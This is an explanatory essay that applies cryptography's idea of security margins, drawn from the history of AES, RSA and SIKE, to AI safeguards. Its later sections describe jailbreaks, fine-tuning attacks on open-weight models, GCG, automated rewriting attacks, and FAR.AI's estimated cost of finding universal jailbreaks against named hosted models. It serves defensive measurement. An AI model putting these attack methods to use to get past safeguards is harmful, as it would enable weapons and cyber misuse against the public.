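# Security margins for AI safeguards: allowing for better attacks

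## What a security margin is and which AI safeguards might have one

A security margin is strength that designers build into a protection beyond what it needs to resist the best current attack. They add it because attacks improve and a protection often has to last for years after its designers finish working on it. The practice comes from cryptography. AI developers have a similar problem but much less experience with it. They filter inputs and outputs, guard the files that make up the model, and train models to refuse dangerous requests, while other people look for easier ways around these safeguards.

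The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) has a clear security margin. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted it in 2001, and it is now the most widely used cipher in which sender and receiver share one secret key. AES-128, the version with a 128-bit key, encrypts data 16 bytes at a time in ten rounds. A typical round replaces every byte using a fixed table, shuffles the bytes, mixes them in groups of four and combines the result with a number computed from the key. A single round is weak, but nobody has found an attack on all ten that is much better than trying all 2^128 possible keys. The best attacks that clearly beat such a search work only on a version cut down to seven rounds, which leaves a margin of three rounds.

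The word "clearly" is needed because biclique attacks do apply to all ten rounds, but they beat the full search by only about a factor of four on paper. Aumasson (2019), in *Too Much Crypto*, estimates that in practice they would take more work than the search itself.

Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, who designed the cipher under the name Rijndael, chose ten rounds to allow for later attacks. In their proposal, *The Rijndael Block Cipher* (1999), they reported that no attack faster than trying every key got past six rounds, so they added four. They gave two reasons for thinking four conservative. First, two rounds make every bit of the data depend on every bit that entered them, so four more rounds add a complete mixing at each end of the cipher. Second, attackers at the time followed a pattern through the middle of the cipher and used guesses to cover one or two more rounds. Adding four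 rounds doubled the length of the pattern they would have to find.

Attackers have since used up one of the four rounds. In 2010 three cryptographers found an attack on seven-round AES-128 that was faster than exhaustive search, at 2^116 steps. Derbez, Fouque and Jean, in *Improved Key Recovery Attacks on Reduced-Round AES in the Single-Key Setting* (2013), cut that to 2^99. This remained the record until July 2026, when Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a way to eliminate one of the attacker's nine guesses. Nasr and Carlini, in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, put the new figure between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4, which makes the attack 200 to 800 times faster. It is still impractical for reading anyone's messages, because the attacker must first persuade the owner of the key to encrypt 2^105 blocks of the attacker's choosing. Streaming that much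 data at a terabyte per second would take about 20 trillion years, according to *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026).

So the reserve has shrunk slowly and publicly. Cryptanalysts attack weakened versions of a cipher partly to see how much strength the full version has left, and each extra round their attacks reach is a warning long before any real harm. Their failures are also informative. Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, suggests that the more significant result of July may be that the model found no stronger attack, and none at all against ten rounds.

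The size of the reserve is a matter of judgement, and cryptographers disagree about it. In 2009 Bruce Schneier wanted to raise AES-128 to 16 rounds, reasoning that a designer who can break n rounds should specify two or three times n. Aumasson would reduce it to nine, arguing that every round slows the cipher and that two decades of work on AES had brought steadily smaller returns. Nine rounds would still leave two unbroken after the 2026 result.

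### Attack cost, required cost and the margin between them

Cryptographers often measure a cipher's margin in rounds, as the gap between the number that attacks reach and the number in the full design. Most protections have no rounds, so it makes more sense to compare costs. The *attack cost* of a safeguard is what the best known attack needs to succeed, whether in money, computation, expert hours, queries to the model or training steps. The *required cost* is the minimum attack cost that the safeguard must maintain throughout its service life to count as adequate. *Service life* is how long the safeguard must hold before its owner can replace it or no longer needs it. The *security margin* is today's attack cost divided by the required cost.

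These ratios can get very large, so it helps to count in *doublings*, or factors of two. Cryptographers do the same with bits. In NIST's glossary, a system that takes about 2^N operations to break has a *security strength* of N bits, so each extra bit doubles the number of operations. Ten doublings are a factor of about 1,000, and twenty are a factor of about a million.

Suppose a developer considers a filter adequate if getting past it costs at least $2,000, and the cheapest method its testers can find costs $64,000. The margin is a factor of 32, or five doublings. If the cost of the same break halves every six months (its *halving time*), the filter stays adequate for two and a half years. But if someone discovers a trick in the first week that cuts the attack's cost to an eighth, three doublings are lost at once and the remaining two last a year. To get the full two and a half years despite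 such a discovery, the developer would have needed to start with eight doublings, the extra three being a *jump allowance*. If the testers had found a $500 method at the outset, the filter would have had no margin, because it would already have been two doublings short.

Any such calculation has two limitations. First, an attack usually needs several resources at once, and whether anyone can carry it out depends on the scarcest one. For seven-round AES, the data is a bigger obstacle than the computation. Second, which attack is the "best known" depends on who has looked, for how long and with what tools. If that attack needs a lot of resources, the safeguard may be strong or the search may have been poor, and the figure alone doesn't show which.

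The required cost depends on who might want to get past the safeguard, what they could spend and how much harm would follow, not on the safeguard itself. A filter against rude jokes and a filter against instructions for making a pathogen could run on identical software but need margins that differ by many doublings.

### The safeguards and what their attackers hold

An AI *safeguard* is any measure meant to stop people from misusing or stealing a model, its outputs or its weights. The weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone with a copy of them has the model. Six kinds of safeguard matter here, and what an attacker starts with differs a good deal among them.

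Most people reach the strongest models through the developer's own servers. An attacker on such a *hosted model* has only a user account, so they can only send messages and read replies. The oldest safeguard against this attacker is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline certain requests. Attackers try to get around it with a *jailbreak*, an input that makes the model give help it should refuse. The effort goes into finding the jailbreak, which takes expert hours and queries to the model.

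Input and output classifiers are separate programs, usually smaller models, that check users' messages and the model's answers and block those that look dangerous. The attacker still has only an account, but now needs a request that gets past the input classifier and draws a useful answer that also gets past the output classifier. A serious project may take many exchanges, so a single successful reply is seldom enough. The attacker would rather have a *universal jailbreak*, which works on most harmful requests in a domain without having to be redesigned for each.

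Developers combine these measures. *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes how Anthropic used refusal training, filters and limits on access together for Claude Opus 4, a model that the company thought might help people with basic technical knowledge to make weapons of mass destruction. Nobody involved expects such a combination to be unbreakable. Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Protecting LLMs from Jailbreaks*, asks, "How much effort would it take to get one of these jailbreaks through?" That is the only useful question if Davies (2025) is right, in *State of Jailbreaks*, that every frontier model remains open to jailbreaks. Davies works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models together with their developers.

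An attacker is in a far better position with an *open-weight model*, which anyone can download and run. The developer has no account to suspend, and the attacker can switch off any classifier that came with the download. Any remaining protection has to be in the weights themselves. Unlearning is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from the model, so that even a successful jailbreak couldn't elicit it. The attacker can respond with a *fine-tuning attack*, which means training the model further to try to bring the knowledge back.

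Fine-tuning resistance is meant to make that further training slow or expensive, or to make it ruin the model for other purposes. Here too the attacker has the weights, some computing power and as much time as the job takes. The effort of an attack is measured in training steps, data and hours of rented hardware. The developer cannot recall a copy once it is out, so the safeguard's service life lasts as long as the model's abilities remain dangerous in the wrong hands.

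To watermark a model's output, the developer nudges the model's choices of words or pixels into a faint statistical pattern that a detector can find later. An attacker may try to remove the pattern from a marked text without spoiling the text, or to forge it by adding it to text the model didn't write. The difficulty of an attack can be measured by the computation it takes, but also by how much quality the text loses, since removing the mark achieves little if the result is gibberish.

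Weight protection is the most conventional of the six safeguards. It uses access controls, encryption, monitoring and limits on how much data can leave a building. The attacker has some access to the developer's network, perhaps through a stolen password, a compromised machine or a job at the company. A slower attack, *extraction*, needs only a user account. The attacker collects a model's answers in bulk and uses them to recover parts of the weights or to train an imitation.

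These protections depend on one another. Someone who steals the weights of a hosted model can use it like an open-weight model. They can run it without the classifiers, which remain on the developer's servers, and can try to remove its refusal training by fine-tuning, which that training may not have been designed to withstand. The developer's margin for jailbreaks then no longer applies to that attacker.

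### Three ways in which attacks get cheaper

Cheaper computing lowers the cost of an attack even if nobody has a new idea. The predecessor of AES, which had a 56-bit key, was broken this way. By 1998 a civil-liberties group could afford to build a machine that tried possible keys until it found the right one. Aumasson doubts that attacks always get better, but grants that they always get more cost-efficient in this sense. Cheaper computing directly reduces the cost of a fine-tuning attack, since hardware is much of that cost, but it helps less with a jailbreak that depends on a specialist's patience, at least until a model can do the specialist's work.

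Better algorithms reduce the number of steps, by amounts that vary widely. Seven-round AES lost eight to ten doublings in July 2026, after thirteen years without any change. The loss was much larger for HAWK, a digital signature scheme that NIST was considering as a standard and that had come through two years of expert review. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the model that improved the AES attack spent about 60 hours on HAWK, at a cost of roughly $100,000, and found a symmetry that nobody had exploited before. This cut the estimated work to break the smallest version from 2^64 to 2^38, a loss of 26 doublings, or a factor of 67 million. The smallest version was little more than a toy example, but according to Aumasson a larger one also lost at least 20 of its intended 128 bits.

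Aumasson had noticed in 2019 that a given technique tends to improve in small steps, while the big drops come from new types of attack. This makes it harder to set a margin, because a trend line fitted to the small steps gives little idea of when the next big drop will come or how big it will be.

Wider sharing can make attacks easier without new hardware or new ideas, because once one person has found a method, others only have to copy it. This matters less in cryptography, where a published attack on a cipher still has to be run in full against each new key. Anyone can read how to break seven-round AES, but doing it still takes around 2^90 steps. AI safeguards have no such protection. Davies compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe, and a recipe that took an expert weeks to write may take a novice minutes to follow. Similarly, one skilled person can strip the safeguards from an open-weight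 model and post the result for others to download.

Breaking a safeguard for the first time can therefore take far more effort, perhaps thousands of times more, than repeating the attack. If the model is hosted, the developer can make repeats harder again by finding the attack recipe and blocking it, so the speed of repair matters as much as the safeguard's initial strength. Developers can't do this for models with open weights.

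### Whether a margin is possible at all

Cryptographers can use generous margins because extra strength takes them little extra work. Schneier (2026), in *The Intersection of Encryption and AI*, points out that adding one bit to a key slightly increases the defender's work and doubles the attacker's. He contrasts this with computer security in general, where attack and defence are much more evenly matched and the advantage can shift overnight. AI safeguards look more like computer security in general, though this is only an impression and the six safeguards may well differ from one another in this respect. Refusal training has no obvious counterpart to adding a round to a cipher, and a stricter classifier also blocks more honest users.

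For each of these safeguards, we need to find out how much stronger than today's attacks it must be to last its service life, and whether its developers can make it that strong with drawbacks that they and their users will accept.

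## How cryptographers allow for attacks not yet invented

In the 1990s, people choosing a key length could find plenty of advice but seldom the reasoning behind it. In *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, Lenstra and Verheul (2001) gave a way to calculate the length from a few assumptions that the user states, so anyone who disagrees with the result can see which assumption to change. They meant their figures to serve for 20 to 30 years, and most of that time has passed, so we can now check them.

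### Four assumptions behind a key length

The user starts with the life span of the information, the year until which it must stay protected. This is the same as the service life. The model can't calculate it, because it depends on what the information is worth and to whom.

The user then decides how much security is enough. Lenstra and Verheul tie this to the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the 56-bit predecessor of AES, by asking until what year the user was willing to trust it. Their own answer is 1982. DES came out in 1977 with a review due every five years, and they assume it was good enough for business at least until the first review. Finding a DES key by trial and error took about 1,100 years of computing on an ordinary PC of the late 1990s, or two days on a special machine that would have cost $50 million in 1980. They grant that certain organisations could have paid for such a machine,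 and assume only that it was no serious threat to commercial users. Confusingly, they call the chosen year the "security margin", though it only sets how much work an attack must take and is neither a ratio nor a reserve.

The amount of computation considered out of reach has to grow with attackers' resources. Lenstra and Verheul assume that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, a version of Moore's law, and that attackers' budgets double every ten years, as US national output had been doing. Between 1982 and 2026, cheaper hardware adds 29.3 doublings and bigger budgets add 4.4. If the best attack on a cipher is to try every key, the key needs one more bit for each doubling. The 56 bits of DES therefore become 89.7, and their table gives 90 bits for 2026.

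The remaining assumption concerns cryptanalysis, the search for better methods of attack. For ciphers with a shared secret key, Lenstra and Verheul assume no progress, reasoning that if someone finds a shortcut against one cipher, its users will switch to another. They couldn't assume this for RSA, the best-known public-key system. An RSA public key contains the product of two large primes, and anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key. Methods of factoring had been improving for decades. The paper lists about 15 developments since the early 1970s, which together had roughly as much effect as faster hardware. Lenstra and Verheul therefore assume that better methods alone will halve the work of breaking a given RSA key every 18 months.

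The RSA calculation starts from a 512-bit number that a team factored in August 1999 with at most 20 PC-years of computing. Under the model's assumptions, the computing needed to break an RSA key for 2026 has to be about 57 doublings greater. About 39 of these doublings cover the gap between 20 PC-years and the amount of computing considered out of reach in 2026, and the other 18 allow for 27 years of better methods. According to the running-time formula for the number field sieve, the fastest published factoring method, 57 doublings increase the key size from 512 bits to 2,236.

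Attacks on elliptic-curve systems, a newer kind of public-key cryptography, had made hardly any progress to extrapolate from. Some researchers took this as a sign of strength, while others thought the systems too new to trust. Lenstra and Verheul allowed for both views by giving two key lengths for 2026: 170 bits if attacks don't improve, and 205 if they improve as fast as those on RSA. They added that any real advance against elliptic curves might be fatal anyway.

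### Why they do not reason from the largest broken key

A simpler rule would be to take the largest key that anyone has publicly broken and require one a million times harder to break. Lenstra and Verheul object that the million is arbitrary and that for some systems the public records are old or don't exist. Their main objection is that such records include only what people have chosen to publish. "Does anyone seriously believe that published attacks represent the state of the art?" they ask. They recount that in 1993 Mike Wiener presented a design for a $1 million machine that would find a DES key in three and a half hours. Someone praised his work and offered him a similar machine, already five years old, for 85% of the cost.

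Cryptographers use published breaks only to measure the effort an attack requires. The 1999 result shows how much computing it takes to factor a 512-bit number, whoever does it. It doesn't justify assuming that 1024-bit keys are safe for a while just because nobody has announced breaking one.

Their suspicion looks well founded in 2026. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models over the preceding months. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and had always been there. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. They first consulted the US government on what to disclose and when. During those months, anyone who judged the affected systems by published attacks was relying on out-of-date information.

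### A fixed price for adequate protection

Lenstra (2004), in *Key Lengths*, simplified the model and measured an attack in dollar-days, the price of the equipment multiplied by the number of days it has to run, so $1 million of equipment running for 40 days is equivalent to $40 million running for one. The DES machine of 1980 came to 100 million dollar-days. By 1982, cheaper hardware would have brought that down to about 40 million, and Lenstra made 40 million dollar-days his standard of adequate protection for every later year.

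For secret-key ciphers this leads to a short formula for the number of bits needed in year *y*:

level(*y*) = 56 + 2(*y* − 1982)/3

The second term adds one bit every 18 months. For 2026 it is 2 × 44/3, or 29.3, so the level is 85.3 bits, which Lenstra would round up to 86. The earlier model gave 89.7 bits because it included 4.4 doublings for growing budgets, a term Lenstra later dropped.

By the same formula, an 80-bit key was adequate until 2018, and the 128-bit key of AES-128 will be adequate until 2090. In 2026, AES-128 therefore has a margin of nearly 43 doublings over Lenstra's required cost. Lenstra didn't take the 2090 date literally, because he thought the formula was of little use beyond about 2050. He concluded only that 128 bits should be enough for three decades and probably longer. He also saw little reason to use a shorter key, because a longer one hardly slows a cipher down.

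Estimates for factoring needed a second term to account for better methods. Hardware was halving the cost of factoring every 18 months, and better methods were halving it again over the same period. Lenstra saw no reason why either trend should depend on the other, so he combined them in the "double Moore factoring law", under which the cost of factoring any given number halves every nine months.

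### What became of the RSA forecast

Lenstra started from a design for a special-purpose machine that would cost at most $1 million to build and would factor a 1024-bit number in at most a year. He rounded this to a cost of 400 million dollar-days in 2004. Under his law the cost would fall to 40 million dollar-days in two and a half years, so he considered 1024-bit keys adequate until 2006. By 2026 the cost would have halved 29.3 times, to 0.6 dollar-days, which means 60 cents' worth of equipment would factor a 1024-bit number in a day.

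Nobody has publicly factored one. On 1 December 2026 the record was still 896 bits, according to the tracking website *Is RSA broken?* (2026).

| Year | Largest RSA number factored in public | Cost of factoring 1024 bits under Lenstra's law |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 576 bits | 400 million dollar-days |
| 2010 | 768 bits | 1.6 million dollar-days |
| 2020 | 829 bits | 150 dollar-days |
| 2026 | 896 bits | 0.6 dollar-days |

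Lenstra and Verheul's warning about public records has less force here. A government might well keep secret an ability to factor 1024-bit numbers for $40 million, but somebody would have disclosed a method that cost sixty cents.

The recorded effort for the 829-bit factorisation gives a rough idea of how far off the law was. *RSA-250 Factored* (2020) puts it at about 2,700 years of work for a single processor core, of which 2,450 went on sieving, the stage that Lenstra's estimates cover. By the running-time formula, sieving for a 1024-bit number would have needed about 200 times as much work. If each core cost $100, which is what Lenstra and Verheul had allowed for a stripped-down PC, the total is about 18 billion dollar-days. The forecast in the table was 150, which is too low by a factor of roughly 100 million, or 27 doublings.

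About ten of those doublings were already there in 2004. The 576-bit factoring record had taken about 12 years of PC computing time. Scaled up to 1024 bits, that makes about 300 billion dollar-days on ordinary PCs, 750 times Lenstra's figure. The difference arises because Lenstra based his whole 2004 forecast on a special-purpose machine that existed only on paper. In 2001, he and Verheul had thought such hardware unlikely to matter much for RSA, though they warned people not to rely on that.

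The other 17 doublings arise because the cost of factoring fell more slowly than Lenstra's law assumed. Between the 576-bit and the 829-bit records, the processor time needed to factor a number of a given size fell to about 1/17, which is about four halvings. Under Lenstra's law, the cost should have halved 21 times. Cheaper processors could have made up the difference only if a core in 2020 had cost about 1/150,000 as much as a PC in 2004.

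This comparison is crude, because it sets software running on general-purpose processors against a forecast meant to cover any hardware, and because it extrapolates a long way from the running-time formula. The 2020 record also made no use of graphics processors (GPUs), which had become much more powerful since the forecast. Factoring software moved to GPUs in September 2026, and the record fell twice in 16 days. Eric Lu reached 862 bits on 3 September and Stephen Weis reached 896 bits on 19 September. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) describes how Weis used Anthropic's model Claude and idle GPUs, and reports his view that many organisations with large GPU fleets could now break 1024-bit keys. If he is right, the cost of breaking such a key may only now be near 40 million dollar-days, two decades after Lenstra's date.

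Neither record was announced with a figure for how much computing it took. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, gives the two prime factors but doesn't describe the computing, and Scientific American found that Lu at first offered very few details beyond a joke about pencil and paper. It would be hard to fit a trend to these two records, or to tell from the years without new records before them how much computing factoring had come to need.

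The pace has probably been slower because Lenstra's halving time averaged several decades of small refinements and occasional entirely new methods. The last big new method, the number field sieve, dates from 1988, and the records of 2026 still relied on it. A trend that includes such leaps will overestimate progress in a period without one and underestimate it in a period with several. A period with several may be starting. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that AI agents working with cryptographers have found cheaper ways to factor 1024-bit keys and to forge signatures made with them. Keys of 2048 bits and more remain secure.

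Lenstra and Verheul's model does not account for the forgery result because it assumes that breaking RSA requires factoring the number in the key. They pointed out that nobody had proved this. None of their forecast applies to a forger who can work without the factors. Ferreira (2026), in *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*, describes such an attack on the plainest form of RSA as not very practical yet, but within the reach of a state.

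People who followed Lenstra's advice could easily make up for an error of 27 doublings by doubling the key length. By his estimate, a 2048-bit number takes at least two billion times as much work to factor as a 1024-bit one, which is 31 doublings. The longer key makes RSA four to eight times slower to use, but faster processors soon made up for that. He and Verheul had also deliberately underestimated the attacker's work, since a key that is somewhat too long does little harm. But if a protection could gain no more than five or six doublings before it became unusable, a forecast that could be wrong by 27 doublings would not help in planning it.

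The required amount of computation has held up better than the law. According to *New RSA number factored* (2026), an 862-bit RSA key is about as strong as a 74-bit cipher key, and the 896-bit record adds a bit or two. The largest public factoring effort is therefore about ten doublings below the 86 bits that Lenstra's formula requires for 2026. That margin doesn't seem excessive, given that one researcher set the record on spare machines.

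### Too many rounds?

Cipher designers usually find the largest number of rounds that any known attack can get through and then add more, as Daemen and Rijmen did for AES. They have no price series to extrapolate, and nobody has a general formula for converting the extra rounds into doublings of the attacker's work. One more round may multiply that work by a thousand or defeat the attack altogether, and cryptanalysts can find out which only by trying.

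Aumasson argues in *Too Much Crypto* that most of these reserves are far too big. Designers choose the number of rounds when a cipher is new and they know least about it, and hardly anyone revises the number as evidence comes in. The resulting reserves are inconsistent. Attacks reach seven of the ten rounds in AES-128. ChaCha20, which protects much of the traffic on the web, has 20 rounds, and when Aumasson wrote, the best attacks also reached seven, using an impractical amount of computation. He proposed cutting ChaCha20 to eight rounds, which would make it about two and a half times as fast. He would also have cut SHA-3, a standard hash function (which computes short fingerprints of data), from 24 rounds to ten.

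In his view, an attack needing 2^200 steps will never hurt anyone, even if later work reduces that number slightly. He applied this view to BLAKE3, a hash function he and three colleagues released in 2020, which has seven rounds where its predecessor had ten. The standards for AES, ChaCha20 and SHA-3 have kept their original numbers of rounds.

Schneier's rule of using two or three times as many rounds as attacks have broken would give ChaCha between 14 and 21, which is about what it has. Too many rounds are also safer than too few, because a few unnecessary rounds slow down a program that may spend little of its time on encryption, whereas a cipher with too few exposes everything people encrypted with it. Lenstra raises this problem for stored data, which has to stay unreadable even if someone discovers a better attack after it was encrypted. Where manufacturers have built a cipher into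 chips, changing the number of rounds could cost more than it saves.

The RSA forecast supports Aumasson, since people who assumed that attacks would keep improving at the old rate were wrong by 27 doublings. HAWK lost nearly as much to a single discovery, which supports the other side. But HAWK was still new, while cryptanalysts had worked on AES for two decades when Aumasson proposed to shorten it. A small security margin is easier to defend for a design that many capable people have long tried and failed to break than for a new one, where there is little evidence to base the margin on.

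### Breaks that no margin covers

All these calculations assume that a longer key or another round makes an attack much harder. Sometimes a discovery makes that assumption false, and then longer keys or more rounds don't help.

This happened to the knapsack system, which Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published in 1978 as one of the first public-key systems. The public key is a list of large numbers. The sender adds up some of them, and an eavesdropper who sees the total has to work out which ones were used, which is very hard for an arbitrary list. The key's owner also has a secret list, in which each number is bigger than all the earlier ones put together. This makes it easy to work out the selection, starting from the largest number. The owner disguises the easy list as the public one by multiplying and taking remainders. In 1982 Adi Shamir found an efficient way to undo the disguise.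 Related systems were then broken with lattice basis reduction, a technique for finding short combinations of long vectors. Lenstra says this technique meant the end of knapsack cryptography. Longer lists did not help, because the attacker's work no longer grew much faster than the owner's.

SIKE, a method for agreeing on a secret key, failed in the same way 40 years later. It used maps between elliptic curves, and its designers intended it to withstand quantum computers. The underlying idea dated from 2011, and in July 2022 NIST kept SIKE as a candidate for standardisation. Later that month Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru showed how to use a 1997 theorem unrelated to cryptography to recover the secret from extra information that SIKE users had to publish. They broke the smallest version, meant to be as strong as AES-128, in about an hour on one processor core. The largest was meant to match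 AES-256, which would have made it 2^128 times harder to break than the smallest, but breaking it took less than a day, only about 20 times as long.

New designs still fail in this way. Facto-DSA is a signature scheme based on factoring polynomials. In July 2026, *A polynomial-time key recovery attack of Facto-DSA* (Abelard, Perret and Shi, 2026) presented an attack that broke every proposed version, including the largest, in under a minute on a laptop. *Kahrobaei–Koupparis DSS* (Ushakov, 2025) showed that an attacker who has one message signed with the Kahrobaei–Koupparis scheme can forge a signature on any other message, whatever parameters the scheme's users choose.

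Lenstra and Verheul leave out such disasters. They give key lengths only for systems they think unlikely to collapse, and admit that a single bright idea could prove them wrong. Lenstra advises people not to use newly proposed mathematical structures until specialists have tried hard to break them. His example is a class of elliptic curves that cryptographers had recommended to avoid a weakness in another class, and that turned out to be trivial to break. Waiting helps, but SIKE was broken even though its central idea had been public for 11 years.

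A discovery can also show that larger keys add less strength than expected. In November 2026 Anthropic shared a new attack on structured lattices, the mathematical basis of several of NIST's standards for resisting quantum computers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers who review reported breaks, concludes that at present sizes the attack would need a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than older attacks, which are already far out of reach. But if the standards were scaled up in a certain way, their resistance to quantum attack would grow much more slowly than people had believed. The best known attacks on today's standards therefore need as much computation as before, but strengthening the standards later may require much larger keys than planned.

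CIRG advises users to choose the highest security level that each application can support. It also recommends building systems in which a broken scheme can be replaced quickly, and using hybrids, which combine two schemes with different mathematical foundations so that an attacker has to break both. Replacing a scheme doesn't protect messages that an attacker has already copied, so anything that must stay secret for decades needs a hybrid from the start.

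## Measuring what the best attack costs today

Most tests of AI safeguards report how often attacks succeed. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, runs the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the chance that a single attempt will get past a model's safeguards. In November 2026, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of succeeding against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance against Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that also measures how reliably models refuse.

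The cost of an attack can't be calculated from its average success rate alone. If every attempt on GPT-6.2 Astra had an independent 1.4% chance of success, an attacker would need about 70 attempts on average, which a script could make for very little money. But attempts are not independent. In a contest that Gray Swan ran in late November, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 2.8% of the messages succeeded. That is an average of about 1,260 messages per person, so if every message had the same 2.8% chance, almost everyone would have succeeded at least once. Yet 3,329 people never did. Some of them must have given up early, but large differences in skill probably also contributed.

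The rate also depends on how many attempts the tester allows. Suppose one model writes a defamatory article on the first request, and another refuses nine times and complies on the tenth. With ten attempts allowed, attacks on both have a success rate of 100%, although the second model took ten times as many queries to break. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue for measuring an attacker's effort directly, as cryptographers do.

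### Queries, hours, computation and money

Queries are easy to count, and a developer can limit them, but their number is a poor measure of the work an attack takes. GCG, a well-known automated attack, adds a string of characters to a request and keeps adjusting the string until the model complies. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that GCG tries 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to find a string of only 20 tokens (word fragments). A person might instead spend a week thinking of an attack that needs only three queries.

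Expert hours are a better measure of that person's effort, and the UK AI Security Institute uses them for some of its results on hosted models. However, the number of hours depends on the expert and on which tricks that expert already knows.

An attack can be measured by the number of arithmetic operations it uses, which doesn't depend on whose hardware the attacker uses or what it costs to rent. This measure suits automated attacks and further training of open-weight models, but is less suitable for hosted models, where the developer does most of the computing and charges the attacker by the token.

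The required cost will usually be in dollars, because only money can be compared directly with what an attacker could afford. Model prices are falling, so a dollar figure needs a date.

None of these units covers the effort of reusing an attack once someone has found it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a rating that does. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Ferreira (2026) compares it to the scores that security teams give to software flaws. The rating grades a jailbreak by how much it adds to the user's abilities, how widely it works and how easy it is to deploy.

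### The computation needed to reach a given success rate

Ehghaghi and colleagues define a measure that combines success with effort. They let an attack work on each request in steps and stop when it succeeds. After each step they record two things: *R*, the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded so far, and *C*, the average computation spent per request. The compute-to-risk measure for a threshold τ is the value of *C* when *R* first reaches τ:

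C@τ = min over λ of { C(λ) : R(λ) ≥ τ }

Here λ is the number of steps allowed. Suppose an attacker has ten requests and each step uses 10 units of computation per request. Three requests succeed at the first step and two more at the second, so half have succeeded. The first step used 100 units for all ten requests, and the second used 70 for the remaining seven. The total is 170 units, an average of 17 per request, so C@50% is 17.

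The study estimates the computation an attack uses as twice the target model's parameters times the tokens it processes, plus the computation used by any second model that helps the attacker and by the model that judges the answers. It tested three attacks of up to ten steps on ten small open-weight models, using two public sets of harmful requests and repeating each run ten times. The simplest attack puts the request in one of eight ready-made disguises. The second uses another model to rewrite the request after each refusal. The third is GCG, which needs access to the target model's weights.

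The results below are for one of the two sets, which has 200 requests. They show the amount of computation, in trillions of operations, at which half the requests had succeeded.

| Model | Ready-made disguises | Rewriting by a second model | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 8.2 | 15.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 22.8 | 38.9 | 399.7 |
| Tulu 3, after training on example answers | 52.4 | not reached | not reached |
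| Tulu 3, final version | 25.7 | 72.4 | 503.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.2 | 31.3 | not reached |
| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 24.5 | 44.8 | 189.0 |

The attack with the highest success rate was often not the one that needed the least computation. Against the larger Qwen2.5 model, rewriting succeeded on 97% of requests within ten steps and the disguises on 94%, but the disguises reached the halfway point with 40% less computation. The disguises needed the least computation to reach that point for every model on which the team ran all three attacks, so only their column counts under the definition of attack cost.

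That column shows much smaller differences between models than the others do. From the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest, the cost of GCG rises 20-fold, or more than four doublings, but the cost in that column rises by only one and a half doublings. Part of that smaller rise comes from the extra computation needed to run a larger model, whether or not the model resists attacks any better. Extra safety training on Qwen3-4B added about a fifth of a doubling. Tulu 3 lost a whole doubling between its training on example answers and its final version, because the later stages, which were meant to improve it in other ways, weakened its refusals.

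An average over all requests can hide categories of harm where attacks cost less. For the Qwen3 model with extra safety training, the cost of an attack varied about fivefold between categories and was lowest for cybercrime.

"Not reached" means only that ten steps were too few. GCG tried 128 candidates at each step, so it made at most 1,280 tries per request, 1/200 of its usual number. Running the disguises against all 200 requests took between half an hour and an hour on a single GPU, or 9 to 18 seconds per request. The measure is useful for comparing models and attacks, but these small models took hardly any compute to break.

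### FAR.AI's prices for the strongest models

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, has estimated the dollar cost of breaking large hosted models. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compares Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI), Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind), Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) and GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI). The tests ran in June and July 2026, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI have since released newer models.

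The team collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 can carry a harmful request on their own. The rest strengthen the attack, disguise its text or follow up on the model's first answer. Few techniques work well alone, but they can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team tested 1,000 combinations drawn at random and 500 put together by one experienced red-teamer, a specialist who attacks systems to test them.

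They tried these combinations on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half the requests ask for dangerous technical details without giving a motive, and half are openly malicious. Sending every combination with every request to four models would have taken more than two million conversations, so the team filtered the combinations in three stages, separately for each model and domain:

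1. Each combination had to succeed on at least four of eight requests.
2. The survivors had to succeed on at least half of 24 new requests.
3. Those that remained went through all 72 requests in the domain, and the team called a combination a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of them.

A success had to be detailed, relevant and useful for the harmful purpose, in the opinion of an automated judge.

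Random search found 63 combinations that were universal in at least one domain for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The whole search cost about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini, or about $58 and $278 per jailbreak. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The team estimates that finding one this way, if one exists, would cost more than about $14,200.

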